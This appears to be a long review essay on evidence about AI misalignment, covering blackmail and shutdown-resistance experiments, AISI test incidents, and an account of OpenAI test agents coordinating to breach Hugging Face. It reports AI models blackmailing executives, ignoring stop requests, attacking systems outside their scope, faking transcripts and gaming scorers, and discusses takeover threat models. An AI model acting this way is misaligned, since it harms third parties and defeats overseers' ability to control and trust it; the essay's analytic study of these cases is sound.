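In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* study, also from 2025, Aengus Lynch and colleagues put 16 models from several developers in charge of email at an invented company. In the best-known version, the model read that an executive planned to shut it down at five o'clock that afternoon. Other messages showed that he was having an affair.

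Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail an executive at a fictional company in 96 runs out of 100. GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta each did so in 80, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict between the model's goal and the company's, no model attempted blackmail. Explicit instructions against such behavior reduced the blackmail but did not eliminate it.

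*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reproduces a passage in which Anthropic wrote that the harmful behaviours came from "deliberate strategic reasoning" and not from confusion. The company also said it knew of no such case outside its experiments. The blackmail disappeared without the threat and the conflict, which shows that they mattered. The experiments can't show what a model would do if it could also complain to somebody else or ask for a review of the decision, because the researchers had closed off such alternatives.

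### What apes taught psychologists

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, argued that experiments like these repeat the mistakes of an earlier generation. The criticism came from within the field, since all twelve researchers worked at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

In the 1960s and 1970s, psychologists tried to teach apes sign language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" when she saw a swan, and many people took this as evidence that she could combine words. Herb Terrace of Columbia University, who had his own chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, spent long hours watching videos of Nim with his trainers and found that they had been prompting him without realising it. One of Nim's "sentences" consisted of sixteen signs, all demanding an orange.

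Summerfield and colleagues think AI researchers also rely too much on anecdotes. In one famous story, GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind to get the worker to solve a puzzle designed to keep out computers. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model.

Critics also object to experiments that steer the model toward the bad behaviour. They point out that Anthropic acknowledged, in the supplementary material to its blackmail study, that the story ruled out other ways for the model to reach its goal and put it under strong pressure. They argue that a model given contradictory instructions in a shutdown test has to disobey one of them. It might waver in much the same way if researchers told it to recommend one dessert and then told it that another was better, and nobody would consider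 that a threat to humanity.

Their last complaint is that researchers attribute human motives to models, writing that a model "pretends" or "understands that it is scheming", although the same model can play a gangster one minute and a nurse the next. A model may therefore play a schemer convincingly without having a schemer's motives.

Much of this is persuasive, and the DeepMind results support the complaint about contradictory instructions. But the comparison with an actor is less reassuring for agents than for chatbots, because an agent with access to a real mailbox can send real blackmail even if it is only playing a part. Anthropic's study was also more than a collection of anecdotes, since it had a comparison condition. Summerfield and colleagues do not claim that scheming is impossible or unlikely in future models. They wanted larger samples, fairer comparisons and less dramatic stories,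 and some 2026 tests provide them.

### Telling newer models to stop

By late 2026 the models in the Palisade and Anthropic studies were out of date. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) used a different method to test seven newer ones. They took recordings of agents doing programming work, inserted a request to stop and asked each model to continue from there. The programming work came from two standard collections of test tasks and from sessions with real developers. The tests covered 50 tasks or sessions from each of the three sources, six wordings of the request and ten points for inserting it, which made 63,000 tests across the seven models. The researchers blocked any commands the models issued, so the tests recorded only what the models tried to do.

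An agent can have a good reason to ignore a request to stop, because a hacker might have sent it, so Biyani and colleagues let the models check a digital signature on each request. They removed the check in a smaller set of runs. In a third set, they hid unauthorised requests in files the models had to read, and the right response was to continue the task. These are the results for Terminal-Bench 2, a collection of tasks agents carry out by typing commands.

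| Model | Ignored a genuine request, with a way to check it | Ignored a genuine request, with no way to check it | Stopped for an unauthorised request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B (Alibaba) | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 (xAI) | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
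| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Fable 5's apparent disobedience in the second column seems to have been mostly caution, judging by the other two columns. Gemini is less obedient than it looks, because it would also stop for almost anybody. The results for Grok 4.6 suggest that such findings quickly become outdated. Its predecessor, Grok 4, was the most resistant model in Palisade's tests, though the two experiments are too different to compare directly.

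The models still resisted sometimes when they could check whether a request was genuine. In the sessions with real developers, they ignored 1.4 per cent of requests, and in about three-fifths of those cases the model had already confirmed that the request was genuine. The most common explanation the models gave in these sessions was that the task came first. When Kimi was told to stop because it had nearly used up its budget, it treated the order as a reason to hurry and wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

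Biyani and colleagues note that an agent would get a perfect score if it talked its operator out of ever sending the request. They also note that they tested only goals given in the models' instructions, so a goal left over from training might produce more resistance.

Like Anthropic, AISI has tested what models do when they face replacement, but in circumstances closer to ordinary work. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) reports no confirmed sabotage by four models on tasks that varied in how much freedom the models had and whether they faced replacement. This doesn't refute Anthropic's result, because a model that behaves well in an ordinary setting may still behave badly when blackmail is the obvious way out.

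### The 122 runs of July 2026

AISI found worse behaviour, without looking for it, in a July 2026 test meant to compare two practice computer networks. It ran seven models on the networks a total of 122 times. The agents had to break in and retrieve a piece of data. AISI gave them open internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the filters that normally block hacking.

AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, spread across 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive its reviewer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real harm.

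Mythos 5 crossed the line in 9 of its 43 runs, but this is not a reliable estimate of how often it would do so again. The nine runs were not independent, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort and later agents found and used material that an earlier one had left online. There was also no comparison condition, because AISI had not planned an experiment on obedience.

The report gives several possible causes. The task was hard, and mistakes in the instructions sometimes led agents to conclude that they could not solve it within the rules. But some agents broke the rules even when they had everything they needed. OpenAI notes that the instructions listed the networks the agents were allowed to attack and some systems they were not, but did not explain how they were allowed to use the internet. A human security tester would probably have known not to deceive strangers, and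 AISI had assumed that well-trained models would too.

A week before the incident, AISI had reported that every model it tested sometimes cheated in its hacking tests by taking a prohibited or out-of-scope action to reach the goal. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6 per cent of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 per cent. When AISI questioned the models afterwards, their answers often did not disclose the cheating.

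### Simulating the next model

After July, AISI wanted to test whether OpenAI's next model would do the same, without putting anybody at risk. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes using language models to simulate the whole environment, so that every website and person the agent encountered was fictional. AISI again switched off the filters against hacking.

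GPT-6 Astra completed an unauthorised supply-chain attack (one that reaches its target through software the target relies on) in 29.2 per cent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent and the older GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, but Astra still occasionally attacked simulated targets outside that scope.

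Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. It received an automatic reply saying to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval, even after writing that the reply was probably automatic. Asking permission is a good habit in an agent, but it is not a safeguard if the agent treats any reply as approval.

OpenAI reported nearly the opposite in *GPT-6 Astra*, which describes a test, based on the Hugging Face incident, of what models do when a task is difficult or impossible. Without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48 per cent of cases and Astra in none. Socket, a software security company, complains in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that the launch announcement left out the less flattering independent findings.

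Both results could be accurate. OpenAI built its test from a failure it had just studied, and a company is likely to fix a failure like that first, so a different scenario can still expose a related fault. Neither percentage measures Astra's obedience in general, and comparisons between models are safest within a single test. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers a newer version, but it measures hacking skill.

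### When a model recognises a test

A language model might recognise that it is being tested and behave better until the test ends. Volkswagen's diesel cars did something similar. American regulators revealed in 2015 that the cars had software that detected emissions tests and cleaned up the exhaust only while they lasted. A language model might do this without anybody programming it to, because it has read a great deal about AI tests. Good test results would then be much weaker evidence of how it behaves the rest of the time.

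In its blackmail study, Anthropic found some evidence that Claude Opus 4 behaved differently when it thought it was being tested. When asked to consider whether it was in a test, the model blackmailed an executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5 per cent of those in which it wrote that it was being tested.

Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. In the DeepMind runs without an advance warning, a third of Gemini's failures included speculation about whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. With the warning, Gemini failed less often, but 89 per cent of its failures included this speculation. It apparently sometimes treated the shutdown as part of the challenge and tried to get round it.

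Summerfield and colleagues would object to the word "recognise". Researchers have shown that models can sort transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use, which is different from a model knowing that it is being tested itself. But a model that responds differently to signs of a test will give misleading results whether or not it knows it is being tested, as the Volkswagen software did.

One remedy is to make tests look more like ordinary work. Biyani and colleagues had two other language models estimate the probability that each transcript came from a test. The standard programming tasks scored above 0.9 on average. The sessions with real developers scored 0.79 after the request to stop, close to the 0.81 for transcripts of genuine use. This is encouraging, although the models being tested may use different clues from the two that made the estimates. Souly also reports that none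 of the four models in AISI's study could reliably distinguish the test from real use.

The July runs had the most realistic setting, since the internet and the people on it were real. AISI cannot tell to what extent the agents believed their surroundings were fictional. An agent that mistook the real world for a test would be less sinister, but it could still do real damage.

### Self-preservation or over-eager obedience

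An agent that wanted to survive would resist shutdown even after finishing its work, and would probably resist harder if its operators planned to delete it. If the agent were just too keen to finish, it would stop resisting once the work was done or its operators made it clear that stopping mattered more. The DeepMind results and Kimi's rush to finish before its budget ran out both fit an agent too keen to finish. So do the July runs, since AISI concluded that the agents were trying to complete the task it had given them.

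Anthropic's study contains the main evidence for self-preservation. In one version, the researchers told models that their replacement would pursue exactly the same goal, so the task gave them no reason to resist. Many still tried blackmail. They may have valued their own survival, or they may have continued the story the way stories about threatened machines usually go. Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* describes more recent experiments in which models, often without an explicit incentive, protected other models from shutdown, which a simple wish to survive would not explain.

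A reader who replied to Google DeepMind's post argued that the distinction matters less than it first appears. The theory never required a survival instinct, the reader said, and Gemini seems to have reasoned much as the theory predicts until clearer instructions outweighed that reasoning. The reader doubted that developers could write an instruction for every other harmful thing an agent might find useful. Another commenter answered that the experiment showed only that models try to finish the task in front of them, and gave no evidence that training had made them want to preserve themselves in general.

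An operator who can't switch an agent off has the same immediate problem whether the agent is over-eager or has a lasting goal of its own, but the cause affects what to do next. Clearer instructions and signed requests help with an over-eager agent, though AISI's rewritten instructions did not fully restrain Astra. These measures would do less for an agent with a lasting goal, which would have reason to obey during tests and wait for a better opportunity. Tests are better at finding over-eager agents, which tend to reveal themselves by breaking rules whenever a task is hard.

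An over-eager agent also seems less likely to attempt a takeover, since it has no use for power after its task is over. That depends on how long the task lasts. A model solving a few maths problems soon finishes, but an agent that keeps the electricity grid running never does, so it would have a reason to resist shutdown for as long as it operated.

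## Incidents in which AI agents exceeded their authority

In July 2026, some agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill kept projects going beyond their own tasks by passing unfinished work to newly started agents when their time was running out. About 700 agents ended up attacking another company, Hugging Face. Because nobody set this up to see what the agents would do, it is better evidence than an experiment of how agents behave when nobody is studying their obedience. An experiment would better explain why they behaved that way, because researchers could change one condition at a time to isolate the cause.

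### The task and the early warnings

The test, ExploitGym, consists of 898 puzzles. In each, an agent gets software with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. Under the instructions, an agent would fail if it got the flag any other way. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it switched off the filters that normally block hacking and let many agents work for days.

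Many of the puzzles probably had no solution. OpenAI said in its August technical report that no model had ever solved 198 of them. ExploitGym's developers had not intended to include unsolvable puzzles, but it is hard to tell in advance whether a hacker could use a given flaw.

OpenAI meant the agents to work without internet access or contact with one another. But they shared a service that supplied software packages, and in May an agent in training left a note there about a file it could not reach: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and began to leave their own. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this later that month. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, which staff traced to agents taking ExploitGym, but the people on duty advised that stopping the run was unnecessary.

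A week later the agents' traffic overloaded the service. OpenAI took it offline, switched to a fresh copy without the old messages, and resumed testing on 7 July. The managers in charge of security incidents still did not know how much the agents were communicating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counts these among several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of them could have prompted an earlier response.

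### Five days in July

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest account of what the agents did next. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the reasoning the agents wrote before acting. OpenAI did not pay METR for the work, but it let METR use its models for free and could remove confidential details from the published version.

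OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents at once. About 95 per cent of those in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Late on 8 July, an agent that had concluded its puzzle was impossible asked for help on the shared service. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were posting there. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

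Within hours, the agents had solved their original problem by working out how to produce the correct flag for any puzzle. They could have submitted it for full marks, because OpenAI's scoring program did not check how they had got it. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and wrongly concluded that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail anyone who had not used the intended flaw, so they spent the next few days trying to fool that nonexistent check.

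One agent did much of the organising. It took over the notes of an earlier agent with the same puzzle, divided the work into projects and sent out hundreds of assignments. Some agents tried to replace the software in the puzzles with an easier version, while others tried to tamper with the scoring or the records of their own actions. The agents developed rules for claiming jobs and vetoing plans, though one gave the others only about 40 seconds to object. After an agent posted under another's name by mistake, some began to sign their messages cryptographically.

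Some experiments were likely to end the run of any agent that tried them. The organisers recruited agents with little time left and sometimes pressured them. One agent with plenty of time left hesitated, then agreed, writing "Sacrifice rational."

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of these projects, because the company stores data from many AI tests and the agents were looking for details of the scorer there. On 11 July one agent found a way in. By that afternoon nearly all the agents then using the message board had joined. They ran code on 41 of the company's dataset servers, downloaded four private code repositories and accessed some internal data.

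### How it ended

Early on 12 July many of the agents, including all the main organisers of the attack, stopped running at the same moment. METR does not know why, but suspects that something outside the agents shut them down. Hugging Face locked the rest out on 13 July. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous agent had attacked it and that it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that Hugging Face did not yet know who was responsible. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

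OpenAI found out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and it did so only because of a problem in its own systems. In a separate test, agents running on a different unreleased model had found keys that the earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. An alarm went off on 19 July, and the next day investigators found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files the agents had stored elsewhere. The two companies then realised that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym tests, told the public on 21 July, and had shut down the research model by 25 July.

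### What the agents were after

METR used an AI system to classify the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack during its busiest hour. Ninety-seven were classified as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as seeking solutions or records of other test runs. METR concluded that most of them were trying to understand the scorer, while OpenAI says they were trying to cheat by finding the answers. The two motives overlap, and METR did not have time to check the classifications closely. But METR's account better explains why agents that could already produce every flag would attack a company. It is also more worrying, because an agent that needs to look honest has a reason to interfere with whoever is checking, even after it has the answers.

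Many of the agents wrote that Hugging Face was outside their task. One went ahead anyway, reasoning, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back, including one that refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another asked the board whether to email a researcher for access to some data, and a third vetoed the idea as manipulation, although these agents were using a computer that agents had hacked. METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

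The agents did little to hide from people. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was behaving somewhat cautiously. At least a fifth of the agents in METR's sample showed interest in tampering with their transcripts, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contain faked commands, all in small tests. The agents' written reasoning about tampering concerned the automated scorer, but people investigate incidents by reading the same transcripts. METR also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read most of the transcripts, and cannot rule out that it gave a misleading account.

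Some agents volunteered to end their own runs to help others, so they do not seem to have had much of a survival instinct. Over-eagerness to finish their own tasks doesn't fully explain their behavior either, since they gave up their own chances of finishing. OpenAI's explanation is that it had trained its models to cooperate using an official messaging tool, and that some learned during training to improvise other channels when they didn't have it.

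The company also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exceeding their authority. In one exercise, an agent had to make a social media post show a particular time, but the page had no way to set one. The agent took control of the computer, changed the time and received a reward. Such behaviour became more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model. This is good evidence for the first step of Christiano's argument, that training strengthens whatever earns the score, but the company was reviewing its own work, using data that few outsiders can see.

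### Anthropic's three cases

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its test runs and found six in which its models had got into the real systems of three organisations. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), a commentary by the Institute for Security and Technology, says the earliest of the six dated from April. The models' instructions said they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them online.

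In one of these cases, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on fifteen strangers' computers during the hour or so it was available. The model had written beforehand that doing this on the real internet would be an actual attack and "not okay", but it then decided that its surroundings were staged and went ahead.

Accurate instructions might have stopped Mythos 5, which was wrong about where it was. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, however, were willing to disregard their instructions, and many recognized that they had left the test. IST mentions another OpenAI model that was told to post its results only in the chat program Slack, but spent about an hour finding a way out of its test environment so that it could submit them on a public website.

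IST compared the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's cases with the AISI test of July 2026 in which agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet. In all of them, someone had switched off some of the safety filters, nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, and the agents had some route to the internet. IST also judged that the agents were trying to complete a task, or to appear to have completed it, and had no broader goal.

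### Did the agents go rogue?

Journalists disagreed from the start about how to describe the attack. Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* said the agent "ran amok". Willison's (2026) *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* made it sound more like a mishap. In a second Scientific American article, *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward denied that anything had run amok, saying, "It was asked to do something, and it did it."

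Woodward's reading explains why the agents were hacking at all, but not why they hacked Hugging Face when OpenAI had asked them to use one flaw in one program. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told the magazine that "rogue" was a fair word for behaviour so far from what OpenAI intended, as long as nobody took it to mean that the model had developed malicious goals.

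In *The Hugging Face Incident*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander responded to people who played down the attack. He argued that an AI system "only doing what it was told" is exactly what misalignment was always going to look like. Bostrom's paperclip machine also does what it was told. Writing in July, Alexander assumed that nobody had told the agents not to steal answers. METR later found that the instructions ruled out other methods, which makes the attack harder to excuse as obedience.

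In Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue*, the writer Eryk Salvaggio blamed people. He pointed out that OpenAI had switched off its safeguards, set the agents impossible tasks and left them a way out, and he argued that the word "rogue" hides these decisions. The evidence supports much of this. Ninety-three per cent of the puzzles that agents discussed on the message board had never been solved by any model. OpenAI also found in early experiments that the software and instructions it uses in its products could make agents more than 100 times less likely to break into systems outside their task. Salvaggio overstates his case when he says that OpenAI didn't monitor the test, since an alarm went off in June. But people then decided to let the run continue, which supports his argument that they were to blame.

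Ann Dooms makes a similar complaint in a column for the Brussels university VUB. She thinks that OpenAI scored and monitored its agents badly, and that talk of AI civilisations brings the company admiration for technical blunders.

Salvaggio also objects to the phrase "1,200 agents", because it makes copies of almost the same program sound like a crowd of individuals. He says a thousand copies can mean a thousand chances to make the same mistake. This helps to explain why over 90 per cent of the agents already using the board joined the attack so quickly. This similarity is not reassuring, because among a thousand human employees, someone would probably have reported the attack to a manager.

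OpenAI's mistakes and the agents' behaviour both help explain the attack. OpenAI's share of the blame does not make the agents less dangerous, so people who want to prevent another attack need to deal with both.

*On the Loose* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calls the attack an early example of an AI system that has "gone rogue". But it also says the models' weights (the numbers that make up a model) stayed on OpenAI's computers, which somebody could have unplugged. A blog post, *…but have the weights left the server?*, demands that OpenAI prove the weights stayed there, although it considers an escape unlikely.

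If the foundation is right about the weights, this was not even a small takeover, because people could have stopped the agents at any time. But they first had to know there was a reason to do so. The agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July, and OpenAI did not connect the attack with its own models until 20 July.

Christiano's reading comes closest to calling the attack a takeover attempt. According to a summary by the podcast 80,000 Hours, he argued in his lectures that it "followed almost the same arc an AI takeover attempt would", except that the agents did not see people as obstacles or aim at full control. This reading explains facts that Woodward's leaves out, such as the division of labour, the faked records and the work passed from one agent to the next. Of the 100 agents whose reasons METR classified, 66 also had a broader interest in getting hold of shared equipment or passwords.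 That looks like small-scale power-seeking by agents that were only trying to pass a test.

Still, the two missing elements are most of what defines a takeover. A fraud and a coup may both begin with forged papers, but most forgers aren't trying to overthrow the government. The agents' behaviour when they lost access also counts a little against Christiano's comparison. When Hugging Face cut off the last of them, one assumed the service was overloaded and decided to wait, and another told the board that its password no longer worked. But METR quotes only a few such cases, and the organisers had already gone by then.

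### What another incident could settle

Some facts about a future incident would help to decide between these readings.

| What to look for | July 2026 | What would look more like a takeover attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions | Many impossible tasks, with hacking filters off | Possible tasks, with the usual safeguards on |
| Whom the agents tried to deceive | Mostly an automated scorer | The people in charge of them |
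| Response to losing access | Some waited or reported it | They fought to get back in or to stop people shutting them out |
| Purpose | A passing score | Control that was no longer any use for the score |
| Where the model ran | OpenAI's computers | Also on computers its owners did not control |

The first row would test Salvaggio's explanation. If agents in an ordinary product attacked another company during a task they could do honestly, impossible puzzles and missing safeguards could not explain the attack. If OpenAI fixed its tests and more capable agents stopped trying to get out, his explanation would be more plausible. The evidence for it would be weaker if the agents stayed inside only because they could no longer find an exit.

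The last row matters even if the agents' motives stay the same. Alexander cites Samuel Hammond's distinction between an AI system that misbehaves and a truly rogue one, which has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control. July's agents were of the first kind. Platformer argues that a model able to escape its test environment could eventually take its weights with it. If copies were running on strangers' computers, the Foundation for American Innovation's reassurance would no longer hold, even if the copies were only pursuing a higher score. IST's scale of warning levels also gives more weight to control than to motive. IST rates the July incidents at level 2, and the top level, 5, means that the mechanisms for controlling AI have fundamentally broken down.

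The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to find out whether agents in such incidents would have been willing to do something worse, a question that METR's own agreement with OpenAI did not cover. One way to test this without waiting for another attack would be to take a transcript from 11 July, insert a message from an engineer ordering the agent to stop, and see what the model does next. But METR had no access to the research model behind most of the attack, and after the incident OpenAI encrypted the model and barred its own researchers from using it. That was probably a sensible precaution, but it means that nobody can now run the test on that model.

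## How much control people are handing to machines now

The attack on Hugging Face eventually set off an alarm, but a gradual loss of control might never trigger one. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose influence through ordinary business decisions, so evidence of this should appear in ordinary statistics. On the grid where engineers approve every schedule, an inspector could ask who does the calculations, who really decides, whether anyone could still run the grid by hand, and who could stop the software. Researchers have far more data on who does the work than on who could take it back.

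### How many firms use AI

Estimates of how many firms use AI depend heavily on how the question is worded. The US Census Bureau used to ask firms whether they had used AI "in producing goods and services" in the past two weeks. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* estimated from the bureau's November 2025 data that the share, weighted by employment, was 11 per cent and had recently fallen by a percentage point. The bureau has since broadened the question to cover any business function. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that the share of firms answering yes had risen from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months.

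Figures from other surveys are much higher. Around the end of 2025, economists surveyed executives at about 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69 per cent of the firms used some kind of AI. But more than 90 per cent of the firms reported no effect on employment over the previous three years, and 89 per cent reported none on productivity, according to @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026). The executives used AI for about an hour and a half a week. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports on a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 small-business owners who had been through the bank's training programme. It found that 86 per cent used AI but only 15 per cent had fully integrated it into their core operations.

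Spending gives a better idea of how much work firms hand over. Ramp, which handles business expenses, can see what its customers pay for AI. Ramp's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) reports that the median firm spent $16.32 per employee in October 2026, while the top 1 per cent of spenders paid a median of $10,200. Engineering teams accounted for 72 per cent of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department. The share from customer service and support had grown from 0.8 per cent in June to 13.3 per cent.

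Most firms have barely begun to delegate work to AI, which is close to the slow diffusion that Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. A few firms, mainly in technology and finance, have delegated a great deal, and AI companies are among the heaviest users.

### Code and research inside the AI companies

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed. A year later the company put the figure at about half. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's shared software in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. Both companies sell coding tools and have reason to publicise high figures, which outsiders can't check. The figures also don't show who decided what to build.

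Anthropic's newer index comes closer to measuring that. It uses a six-step scale from Epoch AI, a research group, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. On the fourth step, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. On the fifth, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. For example, Claude leads when an engineer asks it to find out why a training run slowed down and then reads what it did. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It collaborated on or led more than 90 per cent, and did none of the work without human involvement.

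To build the index, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, including Slack messages. Claude then studied how staff had done each kind of task, and a separate Claude model chose the level, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Having a model judge its own contribution is an obvious weakness. The main alternative is to survey the staff, but METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) warned that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers in such surveys. The 26 per cent figure is imprecise, though the rise since February is large enough that some of it is probably real.

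Anthropic's research has also sped up less than these shares might suggest. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) quotes the company's August risk report, in which Anthropic judged that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. If writing code takes up half the time on a project and AI does it five times faster, the project still takes 60 per cent as long as before, so it goes only 1.7 times faster. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of the code has become the bottleneck.

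Elsewhere, the gap between code written and products released is wider. The economists Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 per cent, but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no matching rise in downloads. Sceptics can fairly cite this as evidence that people still do the work that matters. But companies under pressure look for savings at bottlenecks. If human reviewers are slowing Anthropic down, it has a reason to let Claude do more of the reviewing.

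### Young workers

The strongest evidence that AI is already replacing people comes from Stanford. In 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, to follow employment in jobs with different exposure to AI. They found that since late 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs, such as programming and customer service, had fallen relative to that of workers the same age in less exposed jobs. Older workers in the most exposed jobs had seen no such decline. In the August 2026 update, the gap for young workers was 19 per cent. Because this is a relative figure, it doesn't mean that a fifth of them lost their jobs. The researchers found no widespread displacement.

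In 2022, interest rates also rose sharply, technology companies that had hired too many people during the pandemic began to cut back, and a change in American tax law made software development more expensive. All three would have hurt young programmers even without ChatGPT. The Stanford team compared workers within the same firms and found a similar pattern when they left out technology companies, which makes these explanations less convincing but doesn't rule them out. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked workers' use of chatbots to official records and found almost no effect on pay or hours through 2024, though the tools were much weaker then.

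A fall in hiring would at least fit how firms say they respond to AI. PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* found that the small and medium-sized businesses surveyed were about four times as likely to skip a hire as to lay someone off. Skipping hires would hurt people looking for a first job more than people who already have jobs.

### Who makes the decision

People also consult AI about decisions outside work. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The paper calls people *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. In its example, someone has to decide whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might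 persuade them that the forest is only scrubland, pressure them into caring less about it, or write a public comment for them that doesn't express what they think.

Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the *potential* for this to happen, because a transcript rarely shows what someone truly values. The most common severe kind, in which Claude confirmed a delusion or made up information, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe cases of people handing over moral judgements or personal decisions were rarer. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 per cent of those about software.

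Sometimes the harm seems to have actually happened. People had adopted a false belief and acted on it in about 0.048 per cent of conversations, and had acted against their own values in about 0.018 per cent. Some sent a partner or relative a message Claude had written and regretted it at once, and a typical reaction was "It wasn't me." Sharma and colleagues think these rates are probably too low, because people who regret something may not come back to tell Claude.

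Although these percentages are small, at 100 million conversations a day, one in 1,300 would be about 76,000. But the study doesn't compare these conversations with friends, horoscopes or self-help books, which also give people bad advice about their partners. Claude rated the conversations. Over 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so a rater who marked every mild case as moderate would also pass that test.

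Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, which is more worrying than how common those conversations are. Developers use ratings like these to train models, so they could end up rewarding disempowering behaviour. Moderate and severe cases also became more common in users' feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues could not determine why.

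The study fits Kulveit and colleagues' argument only loosely. Two of its four authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, worked on both papers, and they treat the situational kind as a possible early stage. Someone who lets Claude write all her messages to her boyfriend can stop tomorrow, but in the later stage that Kulveit and colleagues describe, her stopping would not change how the economy or the state was run.

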